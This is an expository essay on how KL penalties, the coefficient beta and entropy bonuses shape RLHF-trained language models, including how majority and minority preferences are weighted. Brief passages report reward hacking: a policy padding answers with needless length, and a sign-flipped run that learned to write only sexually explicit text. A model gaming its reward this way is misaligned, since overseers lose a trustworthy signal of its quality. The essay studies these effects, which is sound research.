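*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula for π* as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence supplied by the reward, and π* is the posterior. A lower β makes the reward count as stronger evidence.

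On this reading, filtering could produce the same posterior without any training. The filter would sample answers from the reference model, always keep the highest-scoring kind, and keep the others with a probability that is lower for lower scores. In the three-answer example at β = 1, it would keep every harmful answer, 37% of the flattering ones and 14% of the plain ones, so 4.3% of the kept answers would again be harmful.

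Korbak and colleagues use the Bayesian reading to explain why training without the penalty goes wrong. The policy that maximizes reward alone puts all its probability on the top-scoring answer, so even a flawless reward function would teach a model to answer every request for a poem with the same poem. They call this distribution collapse and distinguish it from reward hacking. Better exploration wouldn't fix it, because the collapsed policy is the optimum when reward is the only objective.

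For sorting training terms, the most useful part of their account is the distinction between choosing a target distribution and approximating it. The reward, the reference model and β together define the target. Clipping, the learning rate and the penalty to the previous policy only affect how well and how quickly training reaches it, at least in the ideal case. An engineer can judge a change to any of these three by whether training still reaches the target, but that test doesn't work for a change to the target itself, so someone has to judge whether the new target is better.

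Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view offers little guidance on setting hyperparameters. This seems a serious gap for β, because in ordinary Bayesian inference the strength of the evidence comes from a model of how the data arose, whereas here a developer sets it by choosing β. Calling a reward model's scores "evidence" also overstates their reliability when the model makes the same mistake on every similar answer. In the three-answer example, updating strongly on such evidence means becoming confident in the harmful answer.

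### What the policy inherits

As the earlier example of an abusive answer illustrated, the policy inherits whatever habits the reward does not score.

Fluency is the best-documented case. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to judge only whether a continuation was happy or vividly descriptive, and relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. They call the penalty "an important part of the task definition" for these tasks. When they left it out of the run with the sentiment classifier, the model continued a passage about a woman's love with "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

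They also tried an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty, and the published samples are gibberish too, though more varied. This result bears on whether another stabilizer could replace the penalty. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues gave two reasons in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) for penalizing divergence from their supervised model: to keep the policy exploring instead of collapsing to a single mode, and to keep its outputs similar to those the reward model had seen in training. An entropy bonus can serve the first purpose but not the second. A few samples from one setting are weak evidence, but they are what one would expect from a term that pulls the policy toward random text.

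Suppose the reference model refuses 99% of requests for help with fraud. If the reward model scores refusing and helping equally, the best policy also refuses 99% of them. If the reward model gives one extra point for helping, the refusal rate is 97% at β = 1 and below 1% at β = 0.1. So the penalty reliably preserves refusals only where refusing and helping get equal reward.

An accident at OpenAI showed that a model can stay fluent while its content becomes unacceptable. A bug reversed the sign of the reward in one of Ziegler and colleagues' runs. That would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and together the two reversals kept the model regularized toward natural language. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, so the model learned to write only those, even when the prompt was innocent.

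Formatting and tone carry over from the reference model as well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook, describes the intuition behind the penalty as staying close to the style of the model one is training from, which is usually the instruction-tuned model but can be a checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning. A raw pretrained model used as the reference would contribute fluent text but no trained tendency to refuse, while a later checkpoint would also contribute any flaws learned from the earlier reward. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* fairly complains that the field has paid little attention to which model should serve as the reference.

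The KL penalty also tends to preserve the reference model's biases. Korbak and colleagues list offensiveness, social bias and dishonesty among the features that language models pick up from their training data, and warn that such data overrepresents some viewpoints. The penalty discourages the policy from moving away from these features just as it discourages it from losing its grammar. This also affects how well training can serve people whose preferences the reference model rarely reflects. A reward that penalizes offensive answers can outweigh the KL penalty, but only for kinds of offense that the reward model detects.

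### From a target divergence to a small fixed β

Developers first adjusted β automatically, as one would expect for a stabilizer. In one version of PPO, Schulman and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the policies before and after each update. They doubled β if the divergence was more than 1.5 times a target and halved it if the divergence was less than the target divided by 1.5. The starting value of β hardly mattered because the rule quickly corrected it.

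Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to the penalty to the reference model. They had found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end up at quite different distances from the original model, which made the runs hard to compare. So for some experiments they fixed the distance and let β vary:

$$e_t=\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_t\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-D_{\mathrm{target}}}{D_{\mathrm{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t).$$

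The clipping makes this controller slow. If the divergence stays at twice the target, β rises by 2% per update and takes 35 updates to double. The team set the target at 6 nats for descriptive continuations and 10 nats for happy ones.

A fixed β sets the penalty per unit of KL divergence but not how far the policy diverges, whereas a controller with a KL target adjusts β to hold the divergence at a set level. In the three-answer example, a target of 0.58 nats leads to β = 0.5, and the policy gives a harmful answer 13.6% of the time. If all rewards are multiplied by 10, the controller raises β to 5 and the policy ends up the same. With β fixed at 0.5, the same change would make nearly every answer harmful.

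The controller was added for a technical reason, but its target still limits how far behavior can change. A budget of 10 nats is enough for a policy to restrict itself to a kind of continuation that the reference model would write once in 22,000 tries. The size of the budget does not determine whether those continuations are cheerful or abusive.

Adaptive KL controllers can also fail. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) includes PPO runs with an adaptive β that started at 0.05. Partway through training, the reward began to fall because the policy had already moved far from the original model and the growing penalty came to dominate the reward. PPO without KL control reached a higher reward but moved much further from the original model.

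Fixed coefficients were in use from the start, when Ziegler and colleagues set β to 0.1 for summarizing news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. In *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, the tenth lecture of his course, Lambert traces how practice moved from the adaptive controller to a small fixed β, or to none at all in many recipes with verifiable rewards. Hugging Face's TRL library once included an adaptive controller, but its developers removed it when they rewrote the library. *PowerGenie* (2026) still uses one, with upper and lower bounds on β, to train a model that designs power converters.

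A fixed β is simpler and doesn't sacrifice reward to reach a target divergence. But the policy's distance from the reference model then depends on the reward scale, the run length and the random seed. A team that fixes β should at least record the final divergence, since β alone is a poor guide to how far the model has moved.

### Using both penalties at once

Most PPO-based recipes combine a KL penalty to the reference model with clipping. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, argue that the two come into conflict as training proceeds. The policy has to stay close to both its starting point and its current version, and the overlap between the two regions shrinks as the current version moves away. Their remedy is to put both into one objective as KL penalties, where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi_t$ the current policy:

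$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}[A(x,y)]-\beta\Big(\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_0)+(1-\alpha)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_t)\Big).$$

The weight α sets the balance between the two penalties. He et al. prove that together they are equivalent to a single penalty toward a blend of the two models, proportional to $\pi_0^{\alpha}\,\pi_t^{1-\alpha}$. As the policy improves, the blend shifts with it, so high-reward answers that were rare in the starting model incur a smaller penalty.

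They tested the idea by training the open model Qwen2-7B to be helpful. A larger Qwen2 model supplied the rewards and judged the results. Ordinary PPO beat the starting model in 80.9% of comparisons. PPO with both KL penalties but no clipping won 88.4%, and the best variant, which used both penalties and clipping, won 90.4%. It also beat ordinary PPO in 60.4% of direct comparisons.

It is hard to credit the combined objective with the whole improvement, because the runs differed in other ways.

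| | PPO | Both penalties | Both penalties and clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on divergence from starting model | 0.03 | 0.006 | 0.009 |
| Weight on divergence from current policy | none | 0.014 | 0.001 |
| Clipping range | 0.2 | none | 0.2 |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.000003 | 0.000003 |
| Passes over each batch | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Win rate over starting model | 80.9% | 88.4% | 90.4% |

The best variant used α = 0.9 and β = 0.01, so nine tenths of its penalty was the ordinary KL penalty toward the starting model. This made it very close to standard PPO with a β of 0.009, a higher learning rate and fewer passes over each batch. The lower β probably doesn't fully explain the difference in results, because the team included β = 0.01 in its search for PPO and chose 0.03. Isolating the effect of the second penalty would require running PPO with the same learning rate and number of passes.

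The mathematics gives another reason for caution. If each round of training finds the exact optimum and α is above zero, the policy settles at

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/(\alpha\beta)} .$$

This is the optimum for a single KL penalty to the starting model, with αβ in place of β. The penalty to the current policy has dropped out, as it does whenever training converges. The dual objective can therefore change the path and speed of training, which may matter a lot in a finite run, but an ordinary KL penalty could have specified the same final target. A developer who lowers α to make training smoother or faster also weakens the penalty for moving away from the starting model, even with β unchanged.

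He and colleagues then used the same objective to build a simpler algorithm, which replaces reinforcement learning updates with weighted supervised fine-tuning. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, it beat the starting model 92.4% of the time on average across summarization, helpfulness and harmlessness. GRPO, the strongest baseline, did so 85.2% of the time. Nearly all of the advantage came from summarization and helpfulness. On harmlessness, the new algorithm won 85.8% of the time and GRPO 85.5%.

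The team also varied α in this algorithm. Lowering it raised performance and made answers longer, up to a point. At α = 0, the KL penalty kept the same β but penalized only divergence from the current policy, so it no longer kept the policy close to the starting model. The model began hacking the reward with needlessly long answers, 8% of which never reached an end marker.

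## How the KL penalty weighs majority and minority preferences

Engineers usually choose β by watching reward curves and benchmark scores, as they would for a stabilizer. But β also determines what a model does when people disagree about which answer is better. A small β can make the model almost always give the answer that a modest majority prefers. This can happen even with a perfect reward model, whereas the problem in the example of the plain, flattering and harmful answers started with a flawed one.

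### From vote shares to answer probabilities

Suppose that a fraction $p$ of raters prefer answer $y$ to answer $y'$, and let Δ be the gap between the two rewards. The reward-model loss from InstructGPT rests on the Bradley-Terry model, in which a rater prefers $y$ with probability σ(Δ). The average loss over all raters is

$$-p\ln\sigma(\Delta)-(1-p)\ln\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big).$$

It reaches its minimum at σ(Δ) = p, which means Δ = ln(p/(1−p)). An 80/20 split, for example, becomes a reward gap of ln 4, or 1.39. Inserting the gap into the formula for the optimal policy gives

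$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(y')}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta},\qquad\text{or}\qquad \pi(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,p^{1/\beta}.$$

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) derived this result in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. It also holds for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

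If the reference model is equally likely to give either of two answers and 80% of raters prefer the first, the odds among raters are 4 to 1. At β = 0.1, the odds in the policy become 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one, so it gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time.

| Raters who prefer the answer | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
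| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Slocum and colleagues report that published values of β typically lie between 0.01 and 0.1. In one experiment, they followed an existing recipe but raised β from 0.01 to 0.1 because this made the model better at solving problems. By the formula, a model gives an answer with 51% support 98% of the time when β is 0.01, but only 60% of the time when β is 0.1.

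The effect is just as strong with more than two answers. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and job training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. At β = 0.1, with a reference model that favors none of them, the optimal policy recommends a higher minimum wage 99.996% of the time. It recommends education and job training about once in 25,000 answers.

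Whether this is a defect depends on what the model is for. If 80% of users prefer the first answer and the rest prefer the second, always giving the first pleases 80% of them, while giving each answer in proportion to its support pleases only 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). That is a decent argument for a low β when the question is how long a summary should be. On a contested political question, many people would object to a model that offers only the majority's view. Setting β = 1 resembles proportional representation, while a β near zero resembles winner-take-all, and a team can't use loss curves to decide which it wants.

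All this assumes that the reward model has learned the true vote shares. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that real reward models often overfit, so β may also correct the scale of the rewards, and β = 1 need not give exactly proportional results in practice. A team can also lose the vote shares before training starts by taking a majority vote among several raters and training the reward model on the winner alone, which makes an 80/20 split look unanimous. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Diverging Preferences* that this is standard practice.

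The KL penalty can't be the whole cause of the loss of diversity, though Slocum and colleagues blame it, because without the penalty, distribution collapse would leave only the 51% answer. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) argue in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* that the pressure comes from maximizing expected reward, which reinforces an answer in proportion to how often the policy already gives it. On their account, the KL penalty only counteracts this pressure. The penalty seems to reduce the majority's advantage, but very little at the usual values of β. A higher β would reduce it more but would also tie the policy more closely to the reference model, which has its own leanings.

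### The reference model's leanings

Xiao and colleagues found that even at β = 1 the policy matches people's preferences only if the reference model is evenly split. Suppose that 60% of people want a model to suggest tea rather than coffee, but the reference model suggests coffee 90% of the time. At β = 1, the weights are 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for tea and 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 for coffee, so the policy suggests tea, the majority's choice, only 14% of the time. At β = 0.1 it suggests tea 86% of the time. A β of about 0.16 would give 60% in this case, but a question with other vote shares would need another value.

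*Preference collapse* is the extreme case, in which the policy almost entirely ignores a minority's preference. A small β can cause it, as can a reference model that almost never gives one of the answers.

When two answers earn equal rewards, as they do if raters are evenly divided, the policy keeps the reference model's ratio between them whatever β is. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) stress this in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* because equal rewards are common when a program checks the answers. They propose raising the reward for good answers that the reference model rarely gives, until all good answers are equally likely. This goal differs from matching vote shares, and a team that adopts either one is choosing whose answers should appear and how often.

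Switching to another divergence doesn't solve the problem. KL belongs to a family called f-divergences, which compare two distributions using different convex functions. Xiao and colleagues showed that with any f-divergence, the optimal policy still gives each response the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that depends on the reward, so a lopsided reference model still tilts the result. KL is the only f-divergence that matches the vote shares in the ideal case where β = 1 and the reference model is evenly split.

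The team measured how lopsided reference models are by sampling two answers to each prompt from Llama-2-7B and from the smaller OPT-1.3B, then comparing the answers' probabilities. One answer was usually far more likely than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. Length is a probable reason, because if each token has a probability of about one in five, ten extra tokens make an answer about ten million times less likely.

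However, this comparison probably exaggerates the problem, because it covers only two exact strings of text and the same view can be worded in many ways. Users are affected by the total probability of all the answers that express a view, and the reference model may be much more balanced by that measure.

### Splitting the penalty in two

A single coefficient controls both the sharpening and the pull of the reference model because the KL penalty is really two terms:

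$$-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta H(\pi)-\beta H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),\qquad H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=-\sum_y\pi(y)\ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y).$$

The first term is an entropy bonus. The second is a cross-entropy penalty, a charge for answers that the reference model would rarely give.

Xiao and colleagues first tried dropping the second term and giving the first a coefficient of 1. The optimum is then proportional to $e^{r(y)}$, which matches the vote shares exactly. But this change also removes the pull toward fluent text, and one of the published samples consists almost entirely of the word "thank". So they kept the KL penalty for answers that are improbable under the reference model and used the entropy bonus for the rest. With Llama-2-7B at β = 1, this lowered the divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57. However,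 the answers grew from 108 to 254 tokens, and their entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, which is unexpected for a method meant to preserve variety.

Soft Preference Learning, the method of Slocum and colleagues, keeps both terms but gives them separate coefficients, $c$ for the entropy bonus and β for the cross-entropy penalty. The optimum becomes

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/c}\,p^{1/c}.$$

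Setting $c=\beta$ gives the ordinary KL penalty. At $c=1$, the vote shares are not sharpened, and a β of 0.1 flattens the reference model so much that its 90/10 split between coffee and tea counts as only 55/45.

The flattening applies to everything in the reference model, including tendencies that people want to keep. In the earlier example of an abusive answer that the reward model fails to penalize, an ordinary KL penalty kept the answer's frequency at 0.1%. That frequency rises to 3% when $c$ is twice β and to 33% when $c$ is ten times β. A team that raises $c$ to represent more viewpoints therefore needs a reward model that penalizes more of the answers nobody should get.

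Slocum and colleagues tested Soft Preference Learning by training the open model Mistral-7B-Instruct for 5,000 steps on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. They held β at 0.1 and varied $c$ from 0.1 to 1.1. They mainly compared the method with DPO sampled at a higher temperature. Raising the temperature flattens each next-token distribution separately, which lets in stray tokens that make sentences incoherent, whereas Soft Preference Learning flattens the distribution over whole answers. When asked for short stories about a doctor, the DPO model kept naming her Amelia. Raising its temperature to 1.4 produced more names but also fragments of code, while Soft Preference Learning with $c=0.2$ varied the names and remained mostly readable.

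The team paired each of three measures of diversity with each of three measures of quality, using 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. Soft Preference Learning offered a better trade-off than DPO with ordinary temperature on all nine pairs. It also beat DPO on six pairs when DPO used sampling methods that cut off unlikely tokens. Quality fell as $c$ rose, though the text never became mostly nonsense.

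Variety also helped on hard math problems, where a model gets many attempts and needs only one to succeed. For this test, the team trained a different version of Mistral-7B on another set of comparisons.

| Problems solved in 128 attempts | DPO | DPO, temperature 1.1 | Soft Preference Learning, $c$ = 0.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school problems, hard | 48.8% | 54.1% | 58.3% |
| Grade-school problems, medium | 85.3% | 80.2% | 81.1% |

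Plain DPO was best with a single attempt, even on the hard problems. When both methods used a sampler that cuts off unlikely tokens, DPO did best on the hard grade-school problems and Soft Preference Learning did best on the hard competition problems.

These results are good evidence that the split gives useful control over variety, but much weaker evidence about minority views. Even at $c=0.2$, the formula turns 80% support into 99.9% of answers, and proportional representation requires $c=1$, where quality had already dropped. The models' responses to 60 political statements also showed a wider spread of opinions at $c=0.2$ than with plain DPO, but the team did not compare that spread with the opinions of any actual population.

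### Average utility under a KL limit

Vote shares don't measure how strongly people prefer one answer to another. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) examines whether training on comparisons at least produces a model with high average utility, where each user's utility for an answer lies between 0 and 1. A user prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability σ(κ(u(x) − u(y))), so choices follow utilities more reliably when κ is higher. (The paper calls this parameter β, but it is unrelated to the KL coefficient.) The *distortion* of a training method is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility that any policy within the KL limit could achieve to the average utility of the policy that the method produces.

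If each user supplies only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion much below κ/2, however many users take part. RLHF's distortion grows at most in proportion to κ² without a KL limit, but adding a limit can make it grow exponentially.

The proof uses three answers, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The following numbers fit its recipe for κ = 10:

| | Share of users | Utility of $a$ | Utility of $b$ | Utility of $c$ |
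|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 99.98% | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Minority | 0.02% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.9998 |

Nearly everyone prefers $c$, but $b$ beats $c$ in 2.5 of every 10,000 comparisons, while $a$ beats $c$ in 2.2, because the minority's strong preference for $b$ outweighs the majority's mild liking for $a$. Suppose $c$ appears in the comparison data 100,000 times as often as $a$ or $b$. Almost all the evidence about $a$ and $b$ then comes from how often each beats $c$, so the reward model scores $b$ above $a$, even though 73% of users would choose $a$ over $b$.

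This would do no harm if the policy could move to $c$. But suppose that the reference model splits its answers evenly between $a$ and $b$ and almost never gives $c$. A KL limit of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, is just enough to move all the probability onto $a$ or $b$, and far too little to make $c$ common. RLHF moves it all onto $b$. Average utility ends up near 0.0002 when 0.1 was achievable, a factor of 500. Here the KL limit lets a minority of two users in 10,000 prevail, so overweighted majorities, the usual worry, are only part of the problem. Replacing the limit with a penalty does not avoid this, since Gölz and colleagues prove that every policy that is optimal under a KL penalty is also optimal under some KL limit.

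*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (NLHF), an existing alternative, avoids the trap. It learns how often people prefer each answer to each other answer and doesn't compress these win rates into one score per answer. It then looks for a policy that no other policy within the KL limit beats more than half the time. In the example that policy puts nearly everything on $a$. Gölz and colleagues prove that NLHF's distortion never exceeds

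$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}},$$

which is about 5 at κ = 10 and equals the lower bound for all methods. The proof compares the NLHF policy with the best permitted one. Because the NLHF policy at least ties with it in head-to-head comparisons, and because win rates cannot stray too far from a linear function of utilities, its average utility cannot be much lower.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that the guarantee, which concerns the average over everyone, does not extend to subgroups. NLHF also needs a more complicated training setup, in which policies compete.

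RLHF's exponential failure requires comparison data that look very different from the reference model's answers. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the two match, as they roughly do if a team collects comparisons of its own model's outputs. Teams that train on a public dataset of other models' answers have less protection from the failure. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) also cites a result in RLHF's favor, that its ranking respects pairwise majorities if a single person labels each pair. That condition does not hold in the three-answer case, where many people label the same pair.

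### Noise or disagreement?

There is a serious argument for a low β when raters disagree by mistake. Suppose one answer is better, but each rater picks the worse one 20% of the time. The data show an 80/20 split, and a model that reproduced it would give the worse answer a fifth of the time. A low β sharpens the model toward the majority answer, which removes these mistakes. Slocum and colleagues suggest this as one reason quality fell at high values of $c$, citing a 37% disagreement rate in HH-RLHF, much of which may be random.

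The 37% disagreement rate is weak evidence here. It comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), in which Anthropic researchers and crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time. Their disagreement could reflect different standards just as easily as carelessness.

Asking each rater the same question twice can show whether conflicting labels come from error or from real disagreement, which one label per rater can't show. If everyone shares one view and errs 20% of the time, two labels conflict 32% of the time, whether they come from one rater or from two. If 80% of raters firmly prefer one answer and 20% the other, two different raters still conflict 32% of the time, but nobody contradicts themselves. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) recommend repeating questions, changing their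 wording and order, and checking answers to related questions.

Raters were often inconsistent in the few datasets where this can be checked. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. In a dataset of harm ratings, when the same rater scored two equivalent prompts, the scores differed by more than 15 points out of 100 in 29% of cases.

But this noise was biased toward lower harm ratings. The less consistent raters scored prompts about 13 points lower on average, and leaving them out reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this bias may be an artifact, since someone who rates nearly everything as very harmful has little room to be inconsistent. If the bias is real, though, a low β would amplify a mistaken majority on those prompts.

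Other evidence suggests that much of the disagreement between people is genuine. Zhang and colleagues examined two datasets with several raters per comparison and found diverging preferences in 39% of one and 24% of the other. More than 75% of the disagreements they analyzed involved factors such as answer length, answer complexity, or an ambiguous prompt. Standard reward models still favored one answer about as strongly when raters disagreed as when they agreed, even when trained on every individual label.

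A team could therefore justify a low β as noise removal for questions on which raters contradict themselves at random and the majority has no known bias, but not for questions on which raters consistently disagree with each other. Most preference datasets contain no repeated items, so a team would have to send a small sample back to the same raters to tell these cases apart. Even then, it could mistake a difference in interpretation for a real disagreement, because a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who always takes it to mean supportive would both pass every consistency check.

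## Entropy bonuses

Teams usually add an entropy bonus to keep the policy from settling on one way of answering before it has tried others. If GRPO samples 16 answers to each question and the policy uses a certain solution method 1% of the time, the method appears in about 15% of groups. If its probability drops to 0.01%, it appears in about one group in 600, so training can rarely reinforce it, even if it works well.

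### Entropy collapse

Without some countermeasure, entropy tends to fall fast in reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, which is usually called *entropy collapse*. *DAPO* (2025), which presents an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports this in the team's first GRPO runs, where the answers in some groups became nearly identical.

*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* traces the collapse to the covariance between a token's probability and its advantage. Raising a token from 90% to 95% lowers the entropy of a two-way choice from 0.33 to 0.20 nats, while raising the other token from 10% to 20% increases it to 0.50. Policies mostly sample tokens they already favor, so most of the reinforcement goes to those tokens and entropy falls. The paper also fits a curve to runs without entropy control,

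$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b,$$

where $R$ is performance on tests and $H$ is entropy. Performance rises as entropy falls, up to a ceiling of $b-a$ when no entropy is left.

Training probably doesn't have to reduce entropy to improve performance. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) held entropy near its starting level throughout a run, and accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for high-school students, still rose above that of an unregulated run. Low entropy is not always a problem, either. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) describes training that rewards low entropy and uses no labeled answers.

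Besides reducing exploration, entropy collapse can make a model overconfident. Jin and colleagues found that GRPO made their model more confident in both right and wrong answers and narrowed the gap in confidence between them. A small entropy bonus reduced this overconfidence, and a small entropy penalty made it worse.

### Bonuses, clipping and adaptive coefficients

A fixed bonus is the simplest remedy, but its coefficient is hard to set. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model trained safely with a coefficient of 0.001, but at 0.005 its entropy exploded by step 40. The model became almost equally likely to begin with any token in its vocabulary, and its solutions turned into meaningless strings.

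The size of the vocabulary helps explain this. Suppose a model is certain of its next token and training moves 10% of the probability elsewhere. If all of it goes to one sensible alternative, entropy rises to 0.33 nats. If it spreads evenly over the other 152,063 tokens in Qwen2.5-7B's vocabulary, entropy rises to 1.52 nats, so the bonus is almost five times as large for gibberish. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning*, report that on average fewer than five tokens in that vocabulary have a probability above one in a million. They add that long answers compound the problem, because every step after a stray token builds on it. Even a 0.1% chance of a stray token at each step would produce about eight in an 8,000-token solution.

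The right coefficient also depends on the data. Mistral's report on its reasoning model, *Magistral* (2025), describes two runs of a small model with the same bonus. Entropy fell when the training data contained only mathematics and exploded when they also contained code. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a report on practical lessons from post-training, claims that a constant bonus has no stable setting because the pressure toward collapse varies during training. This overstates the evidence, since some runs with small bonuses finish normally, but a coefficient that worked in one run does not reliably work in the next.

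An entropy bonus may also fail to prevent collapse. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) includes a maze task in which the model can attempt the maze or take a safe fallback worth 0.4 points. At every bonus coefficient tried, successes fell to zero within a few steps. GRPO always ended up taking only the fallback. A related algorithm did the same at coefficients up to 0.3, and at 1 it produced only errors. Once a policy is nearly certain, the gradient of the bonus almost vanishes, so the bonus can't undo the collapse.

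*DAPO* leaves out the bonus and changes the clipping range instead. With the usual range of 0.2, one round of updates can raise a token's probability from 0.01 only to 0.012 before clipping removes the incentive, whereas a token at 0.9 can approach certainty. *DAPO* therefore raises the upper limit to 0.28 and keeps the lower one at 0.2. This change raised the AIME 2024 score from 36% to 38%. Mistral also chose a higher upper limit over a bonus. Clipping can also make entropy explode. In experiments for *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), this happened with a lower limit of 0.1 but not with 0.15.

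A third remedy adjusts the coefficient during training, much as the KL controller adjusts β. The recipe in the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) raises the coefficient by 0.005 at each step where entropy is below a target of 0.2. Where entropy is above the target, it lowers the coefficient by 0.005 and switches off the bonus. The Skywork team adopted this rule after fixed coefficients proved unreliable. In an early experiment, 0.005 had worked better than 0.001, but in later runs from a partly trained model, every fixed coefficient from 0.0005 upward eventually made entropy rise sharply and ruined the model.

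Jin and colleagues compared several remedies on one mathematics model, including their own method, which gives less weight to above-average answers when entropy is low:

| | Final entropy | Mathematics, average score | Mathematics, solved within 64 attempts | Coding, average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 0.02 | 45.0% | 71.3% | 12.4% |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 0.54 | 44.0% | 73.8% | 5.9% |
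| Adaptive bonus, target 0.2 | 0.20 | 43.1% | 72.1% | 7.2% |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.37 | 0.31 | 45.4% | 73.8% | 6.3% |
| Less weight on above-average answers | 0.19 | 45.7% | 73.2% | 6.9% |

Final entropy varies thirtyfold, but average mathematics scores stay within three points, so on mathematics the remedies look interchangeable, as stabilizers should be. On coding problems, which were absent from the training data, the runs with higher entropy scored roughly half as well as plain GRPO. A team that chose among these settings by mathematics scores alone would unknowingly affect the model's coding ability too.

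The benefit may depend on the size of the model. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a page in the manual of a widely used training library, reports average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks for a 32-billion-parameter model. GRPO scored 45.8%, asymmetric clipping 47.2%, and a KL penalty on only the tokens that contribute most to entropy collapse 52.2%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the same penalty gained only two points.

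Several newer methods try to preserve useful variety without rewarding randomness at every token. Jiang and colleagues restrict the bonus to plausible tokens where the model is least certain, and pull entropy toward its initial value instead of continually raising it. Hu and colleagues add a random seed number to half of the prompts and train the model to answer confidently given the seed, so that different seeds lead to different solutions. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) proposes reweighting each batch so that updates that raise entropy balance those that lower it.

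### Randomness as part of the goal

All of these methods use entropy to train a better policy, and a team could let the bonus fade to zero once the policy has found good answers. *Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning* keeps the bonus permanently, because the designer wants a policy that earns reward while staying as random as possible. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, trace the approach to 2008 work by Ziebart and colleagues and show that the remaining randomness can make a policy robust to some changes in its environment.

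Researchers trained a simulated robot to push a puck to a goal, then added an obstacle for testing. The ordinary policy always took the same route and almost always hit the obstacle. The maximum-entropy policy had learned many routes, some of which still worked.

Eysenbach and Levine also proved that the bonus protects against errors in the reward. The argument is short for a single choice among $n$ actions with coefficient $c$. Let an adversary subtract $d(a)$ from the reward for each action, where $d(a)$ can be negative, as long as the average of $e^{d(a)/c}$ over all actions is at most 1. The most damaging choice is $d(a)=c\ln\big(n\,\pi(a)\big)$, which gives

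$$\min_{d}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r(a)-d(a)\big]=\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(a)]+c\,H(\pi)-c\ln n .$$

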